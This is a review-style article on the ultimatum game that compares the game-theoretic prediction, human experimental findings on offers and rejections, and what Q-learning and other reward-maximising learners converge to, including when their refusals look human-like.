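# Human-like and rational play in the ultimatum game: models of fairness and the limits of reward-maximising learners

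## The game, the rational prediction and the learner that maximises reward

The ultimatum game is a two-person bargaining game and a standard experiment in behavioural economics. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first laboratory test with economics students in Cologne in the late 1970s, according to Osborne's textbook chapter on game theory, *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2004). Researchers keep studying the game because its results do not fit the simplest theory, which predicts that players who care only about money will settle on a tiny offer. In experiments, people offer about 40% on average and often refuse low offers.

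### Ten coins

Suppose the sum is ten identical coins. The proposer offers the responder *x* coins, where *x* is any whole number from 0 to 10. The responder sees the offer and accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, the responder gets *x* coins and the proposer keeps 10 − *x*. If the responder refuses, both get zero. There is no counter-offer or second round, and both players know the rules in advance. Refusing an offer of two coins therefore costs the responder two coins and the proposer eight.

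In *Game Theory Refresher*, a set of lecture notes built around the same game with ten dollars, Niederle (2009) explains that a responder's strategy is a complete plan for answering each of the eleven possible offers, not a single choice to accept or reject. The plan includes answers to offers that the proposer never makes, and these turn out to matter a great deal. Since the responder can accept or reject each offer, there are 2,048 possible strategies.

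### Working backwards

The usual way to solve a game of this kind is backward induction, which means working out the best choice at the last move, then using it to work out the best choice at the move before.

The responder moves last. A responder who wants only money accepts any offer of at least one coin, because rejecting it pays nothing. If the offer is zero, accepting and rejecting both pay nothing. So only two of the 2,048 plans are best at every possible offer: accept everything, or accept everything except zero.

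The proposer can anticipate this reasoning. If the responder accepts every offer, the proposer does best by offering zero and keeping all ten coins. If the responder rejects only an offer of zero, the proposer does best by offering one coin and keeping nine, because offering zero earns nothing and offering more than one leaves fewer than nine. The rational prediction is therefore that the proposer offers one coin, or zero if the responder would accept it, and that the responder accepts.

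Ozdaglar (2005), in *Lecture 14*, reaches the same pair of solutions for money in whole cents. Osborne lets the players divide the sum as finely as they like, and then the only solution is for the proposer to offer zero. If the responder refuses only zero, no positive offer can be the proposer's best, because half of it would also be accepted. The two versions differ by at most the smallest unit of money, so the difference matters little for experiments in which people give away several coins out of ten.

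### Thresholds and empty threats

Most researchers describe a responder by an acceptance threshold, the smallest offer the responder will accept, because listing all eleven answers is clumsy. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) does this for a sum of 40 units. A threshold cannot describe a responder who accepts three coins and seven but refuses five, or one who turns down an offer for being too generous.

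A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. For example, an offer of four coins and a threshold of four form a Nash equilibrium. The proposer earns six coins, but would earn only five by offering five, and nothing by offering three, because the responder would refuse. The responder earns four coins, and would still earn four with a lower threshold but nothing with a higher one.

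The same check works for any offer from 0 to 10 paired with an equal threshold, so every split of the ten coins can be a Nash equilibrium, including an even split and one in which the responder takes everything. An equilibrium can also end without a deal: if the proposer offers nothing and the responder would refuse anything less than all ten coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Most of these equilibria rest on a threat that a money-maximising responder would not carry out. A proposer offers four coins to a responder with a threshold of four because the responder would refuse three. But if the proposer did offer three, the responder would have to choose between three coins and none, and a money-maximiser would take the three. A proposer who knew this would not give in to the threat. Niederle gives the example of a responder who holds out for nine of ten dollars. Once the proposer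 has offered four, refusing only hurts the responder.

Game theorists rule out empty threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which every planned choice would still be best if play reached it. A subgame is the rest of the game from some point onwards, and here each possible offer starts one. Only the two solutions from backward induction meet this requirement. Gale and colleagues left out offers of zero, so of their forty equilibria with offer equal to threshold, only the one where both equal one unit is subgame-perfect.

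A related idea is weak dominance. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the other player does, and does better in at least one case. The table compares two of the responder's strategies, a threshold of one and a threshold of four.

| Offer | Responder's coins with threshold 1 | Responder's coins with threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
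| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 or more | the offer | the offer |

The threshold of four never earns more than accepting any offer, and it earns less when the offer is one, two or three, so it is weakly dominated. So is every other threshold above one. The dominance is only weak because the two strategies earn the same when the offer is zero or at least four. If every proposer in a population offers four coins, a responder who insists on four earns exactly as much as one who accepts anything.

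A player who reasons through the table will discard the higher threshold at once, but one who learns by trial and error loses money by it only when a low offer turns up, and may go a long time without seeing one. Gale and colleagues based their case against the standard prediction on this difference.

### Money and utility

From here on, rational play means play that maximises a player's own money. This definition is deliberately narrower than the one economists normally use. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, describe economists' working belief that people have stable, well-defined preferences and choose consistently with them. Those preferences can include more than money. Niederle likewise says that the payoffs in a game should be utilities, numbers that capture everything a player cares about, and that writing them in dollars means assuming that dollars and utilities coincide.

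*Subgame Perfect Application*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, offers two possible explanations for a refusal. Either it violates rationality, or the theorist wrote down the wrong payoffs by leaving out people's emotions or the value they place on equity.

An exercise in Osborne's chapter shows how the second reading works. Let each player's utility be the money received minus a penalty for inequality:

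$$u_i = x_i - \beta_i\,|x_1 - x_2|$$

Here $x_i$ is the money that player *i* receives, $|x_1 - x_2|$ is the gap between the two players' amounts, and $\beta_i$ is a positive number that sets how much player *i* dislikes the gap. Suppose a responder with $\beta = 0.5$ is offered two coins out of ten. The gap is six, so accepting gives a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and no gap, for a utility of 0, so the responder rejects. An offer of three leaves a gap of four and a utility of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the responder accepts. The responder's threshold is therefore three coins, and the threat to reject a lower offer is now credible because the responder prefers to carry it out. These choices are consistent, even though they do not maximise money.

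This repair is incomplete, because a proposer who knows the responder's $\beta$ offers enough to be accepted, and nobody ever rejects an offer. Osborne notes that rejections occur in equilibrium only if responders differ and the proposer cannot tell which kind they face. Osborne also argues, reasonably, that if people care about equity in this game, they should care about it in related games, so a preference that fits only the ultimatum game is not a persuasive explanation.

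### The learner that maximises reward

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, requires much less reasoning than backward induction, which assumes that players think the game through. The program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. To improve the policy, many programs keep a value estimate for each action, which is a running guess at the total reward that will follow from taking it.

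The programmer decides what counts as reward. If the reward is only the number of coins won, the program is the counterpart of the textbook money-maximiser.

Q-learning is the method that recurs most often in work on this game. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out the cycle: the program observes its situation, acts, observes the new situation, collects the reward and corrects one entry in a table of estimates. The correction is

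$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

- $s$ is the state, meaning whatever the program observes before it moves, and $a$ is the action it takes.
- $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the long-run reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and choosing well afterwards. The arrow means that the new value replaces the old one.
- $r$ is the reward that has just arrived.
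- $s'$ is the state that follows, $a'$ stands for any action available there, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest estimate among those actions.
- $\alpha$, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, also lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of future reward. A coin that arrives *k* rounds from now counts as $\gamma^k$ coins today.

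Suppose a responder program accepts three coins. Its estimate for that action was 20, its best estimate in the new state is 30, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The evidence comes to 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30. This is 10 more than the old estimate, and the program adds a tenth of the difference, so the new estimate is 21. If the program kept receiving three coins every round, the estimate would rise towards 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30, the discounted value of three coins a round forever.

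A program that always took the action with the highest estimated reward could get stuck on one that did well early by luck. The learner therefore explores by choosing at random in a small share of rounds.

*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the ultimatum game. The sum is 1, and there are three possible offers, typically 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, with the same three values as thresholds. The state is the previous round's offer and threshold, which makes nine states. Each player keeps one table for proposing and another for responding. The players swap roles every round, and each explores 1% of the time. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three choices and nine states but fixes the roles and gives each player an additional table for a fairness reward.

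In this design, the responder program picks its threshold without seeing the current offer. It therefore never has to choose between two coins and nothing, the choice that makes a threat to reject low offers look empty. In another design, also called the ultimatum game, the program sees each offer and answers yes or no, so it learns about each offer separately.

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the best possible values if the program keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, and the rules linking actions to rewards and next states stay fixed. Pairing two learners violates the last condition, because each learner's policy is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. A constant learning rate of 0.1 also violates the condition on shrinking. The proof therefore does not establish where a pair of learners will end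 up, so researchers have to run simulations to find out.

Learners are often paired with each other because of self-play, in which an agent trains against itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, include both current copies and past versions of the agent among its opponents. This training uses no human choices, so any resemblance to human bargaining has to come from the game, the reward and the learning rule.

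### Strangers and partners

The backward induction above applies to a one-shot game, in which two strangers play once and the responder cannot influence the proposer's later behaviour. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, a page in a university handbook on experimental economics, defines the game this way. The incentives are different when the same partners play repeatedly.

Suppose a partner offers two coins every round but would switch to five for good after a single refusal. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting two coins for ever is worth 20, while refusing once and then receiving five coins a round is worth 45. A pure money-maximiser should therefore refuse, as it should whenever its discount factor is above 0.4. A more short-sighted learner should take the two coins. With a stranger, the choice is between two coins and nothing, whatever the discount factor.

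The programs of Zheng and colleagues act as long-term partners. Each remembers the last round with the same opponent and gives weight to later rounds, so it may refuse an offer simply because refusing raises its total reward. Gale and colleagues model players who play many rounds but meet a new opponent each time. These players gain experience of the game, but they cannot train a particular proposer to offer more.

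People may not distinguish one-shot games from repeated ones. Osborne suggests that because most daily dealings are with people we will meet again, we usually benefit from punishing mean offers and being known for it, and that subjects may apply this rule of thumb in a laboratory, where it earns them nothing. On this account, refusing an offer in a one-shot game is a habit from repeated play, whereas on the equity account it is a preference. Osborne judged the evidence of the time to be broadly consistent with both.

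An artificial player that bargains as people do has to match them in both roles, making offers and responding to them. People often refuse low offers, so a program that always offered four coins and accepted everything would match the average human offer but not how people respond. The player has to reproduce both the spread of human offers and the rejection curve, which gives the probability that people refuse an offer of each size. Judging someone else's artificial player also requires knowing what it received as reward, whether it learned from any human choices, and whether it expected to meet the same partner again.

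## The human behaviour to be reproduced

The evidence begins with *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), in which students divided real sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered exactly half, which was the most common offer. The average offer was 37%, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

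The experiment also included a second session a week later, when the players already knew the game. The average offer fell to 32%, only 2 of the 21 proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. Familiarity with the game moved proposers only about five percentage points towards the rational prediction and did not end refusals. These figures are rough because, with only 21 pairs, a single refusal changes the rejection rate by nearly five percentage points.

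### Ten rounds in four countries

A decade later, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, gave players more practice and compared countries. According to Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, each pair divided 1,000 tokens in steps of 5. Players kept the same role for ten rounds but met a different opponent each time and learned only the result of their own negotiation, so each round was still a one-shot game.

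The rational prediction here is an offer of 0 or 5 tokens. The table gives the most common offers, converted from the proposers' demands.

| Country | Most common offer, round 1 | Most common offer, round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 | 500 |
| Slovenia (then part of Yugoslavia) | 500 | 500 |
| Japan | 500 | 450 and 400 |
| Israel | 500 | 400 |

After ten rounds, the most common offer was still at least 400 tokens in all four countries. Offers also diverged between countries as players gained practice. By the final round, the spread of offers differed significantly between every pair of countries except the United States and Slovenia, and it differed more between countries than between groups within one country. Disagreements were frequent in every country. Translation, currency and experimenters probably do not explain the differences, because prices in a market game run by the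 same team converged in every country.

### Averages over many experiments

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pools 75 results from 37 papers covering 25 countries. It includes only standard games played for real money by two individuals who did not know each other's names, and excludes experiments in which the proposer had just a few splits to choose from. The average offer was 40.4% of the money, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Rejection rates varied much more between experiments than offers did.

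Most of these results come from students playing for small sums. In 64% of the results, most of the subjects were students of economics or business, and 28 of the 75 results came from the United States. The median sum was $10, but a few high-stakes experiments raised the mean to about $37.

A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, applied stricter rules, excluding repeated play with the same partner, sums below $4 and experiments in which subjects had already played another game. Across 96 results from 29 countries, the average offer was 41.5%. Correcting for publication bias raised the estimate to 42.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40.9% to 44.3%. Because the two reviews agree, an average of about 40% is one of the most reliable figures in this literature, although they draw on many of the same experiments.

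We can infer little about individual proposers from the average offer. The average would be 40% if everyone offered 40%, but also if half of all proposers offered 50% and the other half 30%. Oosterbeek and colleagues regretted that most papers did not report the spread of offers, so they could not recover it in their review. Fitting an artificial player to human behaviour therefore requires the individual choices from at least one experiment as well as the pooled averages.

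### The offer that earns the most

An offer of 40% looks generous, but it may be a good way to make money. Let *x* be the offer as a percentage of the sum and *a(x)* the probability that the responder accepts it, which is one minus the height of the rejection curve. The proposer's average earnings, as a percentage of the sum, are

$$E(x) = (100 - x)\,a(x)$$

A higher offer leaves the proposer with less but makes acceptance more likely. The best offer depends on how steeply acceptance rises.

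The two reviews give rough points on the acceptance curve. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, most responders refuse offers of 20% or less. Oosterbeek and colleagues report an average offer of 40% and an average acceptance rate of about 84%. A straight line from no acceptance at an offer of zero to full acceptance at an even split runs close to both points. That line gives the following earnings.

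| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 32 |
| 30% | 60% | 70 | 42 |
| 40% | 80% | 60 | 48 |
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 50 |

On this line the best offer is half, even for a proposer with no interest in fairness, because each step up to 50% gains more from higher acceptance than it gives away. But an offer of 40% earns only two points less. With the reviews' figure of 84% acceptance, it would earn 60 × 0.84, or about 50, the same as an even split. The line is too crude to show which of the two offers is better, and 84% is an average over offers of all sizes rather than the acceptance rate at exactly 40%. An offer of 20% is clearly worse, since it earns less than 40 if fewer than half of responders accept.

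The straight line describes a population whose acceptance thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, with an average of 25%. Because responders differ and the proposer does not know which one they face, a proposer who wants only money and does not mind risk should offer more than the average threshold to this population. An offer of 25% would be refused half the time and earn 37.5% of the total on average, a quarter less than an even split. *Social preferences across different populations* assumes that such a proposer offers the average threshold, which is wrong in general.

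A responder who refuses an offer in a one-shot game loses money. Refusals are therefore strong evidence against money-maximising, whereas generous offers are weak evidence, since a selfish proposer might make them to avoid a refusal. A program can learn to make human-looking offers by playing against people who refuse low ones, but to look human as a responder it has to give up money.

### Taking away the right to refuse

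The dictator game can show whether proposers share money out of kindness or only for fear of refusal. One player divides the money and the other must accept the split. A player who wants only money therefore gives nothing.

In 1994, Forsythe and colleagues tested what they called the fairness hypothesis, that fairness alone explains proposers' offers. If it did, offers would be the same whether or not the responder could refuse them. Offers were significantly larger in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse, than in the dictator game, where the responder cannot.

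*Social preferences across different populations* repeats the comparison with 144 dictator results and the 96 ultimatum results. The average gift was 25.3%, about 16 points below the average ultimatum offer. After the correction for selective publication, gifts averaged 30.6% and the gap was 12 points. So the threat of refusal matters, but without it people still give more than half of the average ultimatum offer.

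Proposers differ in their motives, so an average offer that is a little over half kindness and the rest strategy need not describe any one of them. Someone who would give half anyway has no reason to offer more when the other player can refuse, while someone who would otherwise give nothing may offer 40% only to avoid a refusal. Dictators' gifts vary in this way. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite a review by Engel (2011) in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3%. If that average includes the 36% who gave nothing, the others gave about 44% on average. An artificial dictator that always gave 28% would therefore match the average but behave like very few human dictators.

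### Larger sums

Proposers in the ultimatum game offer almost the same share when the stakes are raised, which suggests that their fairness is not just a result of the small sums used in laboratories. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies that had varied the sum, with 3,233 participants in total. Raising the stakes lowered the share offered by 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely offers vary from person to person) in the ultimatum game and by 0.14, a small effect, in the dictator game.

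Larney and colleagues had expected the size of the sum to affect offers differently in the two games. Giving away the same share of a larger sum costs the proposer more, which should lower offers in both. But in the ultimatum game a refusal also costs the proposer more, so a cautious proposer will offer more to avoid it. This second effect is absent from the dictator game because the recipient cannot refuse.

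Most of the individual experiments used modest sums. Hoffman and colleagues found no significant difference in offers between $10 and $100. Slonim and Roth found none between 60, 300 and 1,500 Slovak crowns, or roughly $2 to $48. In northeast India, Andersen and colleagues compared sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, from about 41 cents to $410, and found that proposers offered a significantly smaller share at the higher stakes. This result is the best reason to be cautious about applying the laboratory average to very large sums, since a thousandfold range can reveal an effect that a comparison of $5 with $10 would miss.

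Responders react to the stakes more clearly than proposers do. Oosterbeek and colleagues found lower rejection rates where the sum was larger relative to the country's income per head. Increasing the sum by 48% from its average reduced rejections by as much as raising the share offered by one percentage point.

Those two changes are worth very different amounts of money to the responder. If the offer is 40% of $37, or $14.80, enlarging the sum by 48% and keeping the offer at 40% gives the responder about $7.10 more. Raising the offer to 41% of the original sum gives the responder 37 cents more. Responders evidently care a great deal about their share, as well as about the cash. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, so the exact rate at which the two changes trade off is less reliable than the direction of their effects.

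### Differences between populations

The average offer of 40% is not universal. The lowest well-known average is 26%, which Henrich recorded among 21 Machiguenga participants in the Peruvian Amazon. By contrast, Buchan and colleagues recorded an average of 51% among 11 participants in Japan. Henrich and a larger team later found substantial differences across 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. Offers tended to be higher where people were more involved in markets. But Larney and colleagues note that none of the societies studied fits the textbook prediction of near-zero offers that everyone accepts.

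The differences between countries have been hard to explain. Oosterbeek and colleagues object that a typical cross-country study uses one city per country, so a contrast between Pittsburgh and Tokyo may be no larger than one between two American cities. They also note that Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, while Buchan and colleagues found the reverse.

Their own analysis grouped the results into eight regions. Offers did not differ significantly between regions, but rejections did. For offers of the same size, responders in Asia refused more often than those in the United States, and responders in the western United States refused less often than those in the east. National scores for individualism, trust, attitudes to competition, income and inequality explained none of the variation. Only respect for authority was related to the results, with lower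 offers in countries that scored higher on it. This could easily be chance, because many traits were tested and only 13 countries had scores for this one.

Economic development seems to be more closely related to giving than to bargaining. *Social preferences across different populations* estimates what people would offer in each game at the lowest and highest levels of development in its data.

| Level of development | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Gap |
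|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.5% | 36.5% | 6.0 points |
| Highest | 38.3% | 20.6% | 17.7 points |

The gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts is statistically significant only at the highest level of development. People in poorer countries therefore appear to give almost as much when nobody can refuse, whereas in richer countries much of the ultimatum offer looks like caution about rejection. The paper's conclusion that people in less developed countries tend to be fairer goes too far, because experiments in poorer countries more often take place outside a laboratory, while nearly all laboratory subjects are students. Controlling for the laboratory setting weakens the link between development and dictator gifts by nearly half on the main measure, but does not remove it. The lack of a significant gap in poorer countries also does not prove that the two offers are equal.

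Anyone building a "human-like" artificial player therefore needs to specify which population it should resemble. A program fitted to American students may be a poor model of the Machiguenga, and a program that offers 26% is not necessarily less human-like than one that offers 45%.

### How the question is put

Experimenters collect responders' choices in two ways. Usually the responder sees the proposer's offer and accepts or rejects it. Under the strategy method, the responder commits to an answer for every possible offer, or to an acceptance threshold, before learning what the proposer offered. The method is popular because it shows how a person would respond to low offers that proposers seldom make.

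The choice of procedure affects how people respond, though it should make no difference to a money-maximiser. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher under the strategy method, in a sample with an average rejection rate of only 16%. All the strategy-method experiments in their data asked responders for a threshold. Cochard and Flage also found that responders demanded more when they had to answer in advance.

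One explanation, which Oosterbeek and colleagues take from Güth and Tietz, is that the strategy method strengthens considerations of fairness. Alternatively, people may find it easier to announce a strict threshold while the money is hypothetical than to stick to it once they are offered a definite amount. Whatever the cause, the gap is large enough to make a comparison between programs and people misleading if the two responded under different methods. The Q-learning programs of Zheng and colleagues choose a threshold without seeing the offer, so they should be compared with human data from the strategy method. Programs that answer offers one at a time should be compared with data from people who did the same.

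The reviews differ on whether proposers make higher offers when responders use the strategy method. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that they do, but *Social preferences across different populations*, which used a different selection of experiments, found no significant effect.

People also respond to whether they are sharing a gain or a loss, even when the final amounts are identical. In the typical design that Cochard and Flage describe, each player receives $10 and the pair then has to share a loss of $10. If the responder rejects the proposed split, both lose their $10. A responder who accepts a loss of $7 ends up with $3, the same as accepting an offer of $3 out of $10 in the ordinary game. Yet across 33 studies of dictator and ultimatum games with losses, Cochard and Flage found that responders demanded significantly more when sharing losses. Proposers were also fairer, though that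 result was significant only after allowing for differences in experimental procedure. A program whose only input is the final payoff cannot reproduce these differences.

### Refusing an offer, then asking for less

Real bargaining rarely ends with the first refusal. Researchers extend the ultimatum game by letting the responder make a counteroffer, but the sum to be divided shrinks between rounds.

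Suppose two players have 100 to divide, and the first player offers the responder a share. If the responder refuses, the sum falls to 40 and the responder proposes how to split it. If the first player then refuses, both get nothing. Backward induction starts from this last round. A money-maximising first player would accept almost anything there, so the responder could keep nearly all of the 40. The responder should therefore refuse any opening offer well below 40, so the first player should offer about 40.

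In this longer game, a responder can have a purely financial reason to refuse an offer. A responder who turns down 30 and then demands 39 of the remaining 40 may end up with more money. But Ochs and Roth (1989) found that some people refused an offer and then proposed a split that gave them less than they had just turned down. In the example, a responder would do this by refusing 30 and then proposing to split the 40 equally. If the first player agrees, the responder gets 20, giving up 10 to cut the first player's earnings from 70 to 20.

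Economists call this a disadvantageous counteroffer. Unlike an ordinary refusal, it cannot be explained as a failed attempt to earn more, because the responder would have lost money even if the first player had accepted it. The motive is still unclear. The responder may want equality, may want to punish the first player, or may have refused in annoyance without working out how little would be left. Using this behaviour as a test also requires attention to how much the sum shrinks. If it fell only to 80, an equal split would give the responder 40, and refusing 30 to get it would be profitable.

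Researchers have sometimes used longer games to defend the standard theory. Falk's slides contrast the 1982 results with a 1985 paper by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, under the heading that standard theory does predict well. A decade after that paper, Roth and Erev reviewed one-round and longer games and judged that behaviour in both typically departs from the subgame-perfect prediction.

### Target facts

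Anyone who presents an artificial player as a model of human bargaining should check it against these facts:

1. Offers average about 40% of the sum. Half is the most common offer among first-time players, and offers close to zero are rare.
2. Responders refuse about 16% of offers overall, and most of them refuse offers of 20% or less. The probability of refusal falls as the share rises.
3. Over the usual range of stakes, a larger sum hardly changes the share that proposers offer, but it makes responders somewhat less likely to refuse.
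4. When the other player cannot refuse, the average gift drops to between 25% and 30%. It does not drop to zero.
5. Responders who state a threshold in advance refuse more often than those who answer an actual offer, by about 13 percentage points.
6. When the sum shrinks between rounds, some people refuse an offer and then propose a split that would leave them with less.
7. People differ. Some dictators give nothing while others give close to half, responders have different thresholds, and average offers range from about 25% to 57% across the groups that researchers have tested. A model has to reproduce this spread as well as the averages.

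## What a plain reward maximiser learns, and when it looks fair

A program that earns reward only for the coins it wins has no reason to refuse a stranger's offer, and trial and error will not give it one. Take a responder that sees each offer, answers yes or no, and never meets the same proposer twice. Accepting an offer of *x* coins pays *x*, and refusing pays nothing. Under Q-learning the two estimates therefore move towards

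$$Q(x,\text{accept}) = x + \gamma V \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(x,\text{refuse}) = \gamma V$$

where *V* is the value of playing on with other strangers. The next proposer does not know how the responder answered, so *V* is the same in both expressions and the gap between them is always *x*, whatever the discount factor.

The program quickly learns to accept any positive offer it sees often. If it ignores future rounds, both estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, then accepting a single coin once raises the estimate for accepting to 0.1, above the zero for refusing. A bad starting estimate only delays this result, provided the program sometimes explores. If the estimate for refusing starts at 5, each refusal shrinks it by a tenth but never brings it to zero, so a program that never explored would refuse for ever. If the program accepts one coin while exploring, the estimate for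 accepting rises to 0.1. The estimate for refusing falls below that after 38 refusals, and the program then switches to accepting.

### Random choices do not look like human refusals

Many programs choose with some randomness, which produces occasional refusals. A common rule is softmax, which makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones. The probability of each action is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where *T*, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. If the estimates are correct, the term for future rounds cancels, and the probability of refusing is

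$$P(\text{refuse } x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{x/T}}$$

For any positive offer, $e^{x/T}$ is greater than 1, so the probability of refusal is below one half at every temperature. Most people refuse offers of 20% or less, and no choice of *T* can reproduce that. The table gives the probabilities for two offers from a sum of ten coins.

| Temperature (coins) | Refuses an offer of one | Refuses an offer of five |
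|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 38% | 8% |
| 10 | 48% | 38% |

At a higher temperature, the program refuses offers of one coin closer to half the time, but it also refuses more than a third of even splits, which people almost always accept.

The rule also gets the effect of stakes wrong, because it depends on the amount of cash offered and not on the share. With a temperature of $2, a responder refuses $2 out of $10 about 27% of the time and $20 out of $100 almost never. Human responders also become more willing to accept as the sum grows, but far more gradually. A program that explores by picking an answer at random in 1% of rounds fits no better, because it refuses any positive offer 0.5% of the time, whatever its size.

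The program will refuse more often than not only if it estimates that refusing is worth more than accepting. That can happen if its reward includes something besides money, if a refusal changes later offers, or if its estimates are wrong. Roth and Erev's learning model and the noisy population dynamics of Gale and colleagues both depend on learning that corrects errors slowly.

### Setting a threshold in advance

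The argument changes if the responder must choose a threshold before it sees the offer. When proposers always offer five coins, every threshold from zero to five earns the same. If proposers explore in 1% of rounds by choosing any offer from zero to ten at random, a threshold of five earns about 0.009 coins less per round than a threshold of one. This difference is less than 0.2% of the responder's income, so a learner with noisy estimates may take a very long time to detect it.

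Such a program can even produce a human-looking rejection curve. If it uses softmax choice with a temperature of one coin and learns from proposers who always offer five, it will choose each threshold from zero to five about equally often. If a proposer then offers one coin, the program refuses about 67% of the time, because only thresholds of zero and one would accept. It refuses two coins about half the time, four coins 17% of the time and five coins less than 1% of the time. It refuses low offers because thresholds from zero to five all earned the same reward during training, so it never learned to prefer the lower ones.

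People also refuse more often when they state in advance the lowest offer they will accept, but only by about 13 percentage points. With the same change, a reward maximiser can go from accepting nearly every offer to refusing most low ones. A claim that a program has learned to reject unfair offers is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the program saw before it chose.

Learning a bargaining strategy before play does not particularly favour fair splits. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) studies learners that fix their whole strategy beforehand, with the ultimatum game as the one-round case. It gives conditions under which they converge to an unequal Nash equilibrium.

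### When learning leads to subgame-perfect play

In *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, Jehiel and Samet (2000) prove that players can learn the backward-induction solution by trial and error. Each player records the average payoff that has followed each of their moves. At every turn, they pick the move with the highest average, except for a small chance of picking at random. If all players do this and the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, then with probability one they eventually play it, apart from their random moves.

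In the ultimatum game, the responder's average payoffs settle first, because its payoff follows immediately from its answer. Once the responder accepts nearly everything, the smallest offer earns the proposer the most on average. Neither player needs to know the rules or the other's payoffs in advance.

Averaging matters here because a proposer that remembered only its latest payoff would stop offering one coin after a single accidental refusal. Jehiel and Samet give an example with one player, who can reach a payoff of 10 but sometimes slips at the last step and gets −10. A player that explores and remembers only its last payoff ends up with a safe payoff of 2 about half the time.

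Other learning rules lead to the same outcome. Laslier and Walliser prove in *A reinforcement learning process in extensive form games* that play converges to it with probability one when players choose each move in proportion to the total payoff it has brought them so far. Refusing adds nothing to its total, so the chance of refusal falls as accepting earns more. Suppose that accepting and refusing each start with a credit of one coin. After eight acceptances of a one-coin offer, accepting has nine coins and refusing still has one, so the chance of refusal is 10%. After eight acceptances of a five-coin offer, it is about 2%. The program keeps refusing low offers for longer, but from this even start it never refuses any offer more than half the time.

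In *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games*, Pak (2006) requires such rules to value each action by a record of its past payoffs plus an error that fades as the player takes that action more often. If an action comes to bring the same payoff almost every time, the record must settle on that payoff. One example is a player who judges an action by recalling one of its past results at random and occasionally misremembers. Under these conditions players try every action infinitely often, so refusals never stop completely, but the fraction of rounds that follow the subgame-perfect path tends to one.

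Pak's theorem excludes games in which two outcomes pay one player the same but pay another player different amounts. This rules out the ten-coin game, because the responder gets nothing whether they accept or refuse an offer of zero, and the proposer gets nothing whether an offer of ten is accepted or refused. If offers are limited to between one and nine coins, the theorem applies and predicts an offer of one coin.

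Learners can converge fairly quickly. Pak simulated 1,000 random games, playing each one 2,000 times. In every game, three players each moved once. The player with the faulty memory overtook learners with a constant exploration rate before the 400th play. A learner that never explored became stuck on poor actions. But 400 plays is still far more than the ten rounds subjects played in the four-country experiment.

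These results assume players who care only about the current round, so they do not cover Q-learners that weigh later rounds and face each other repeatedly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Hu and Wellman's finding that independent Q-learners converged in 20% of trials of a grid game, while a method that computes equilibria as it learns converged in all of them.

### Early learning agents

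Zhong, Kimbrough and Wu (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, show how much the outcome depends on memory and on the opponent. In their first experiment, a proposer divided 63 units and the responder saw the offer before answering. Both players were programs that averaged the past rewards of each action and had no memory of the previous round. The responder learned to accept, and the offer settled below 10 in every run, including at 3 in the run they print.

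Chance events in the early rounds probably explain why the offer did not always fall to 1. In the printed run, the untrained responder refused offers of 19, 6 and 1 in the first three rounds and then accepted 37. An offer refused the first time it was made had an average reward of zero, so the proposer would return to it only by exploring.

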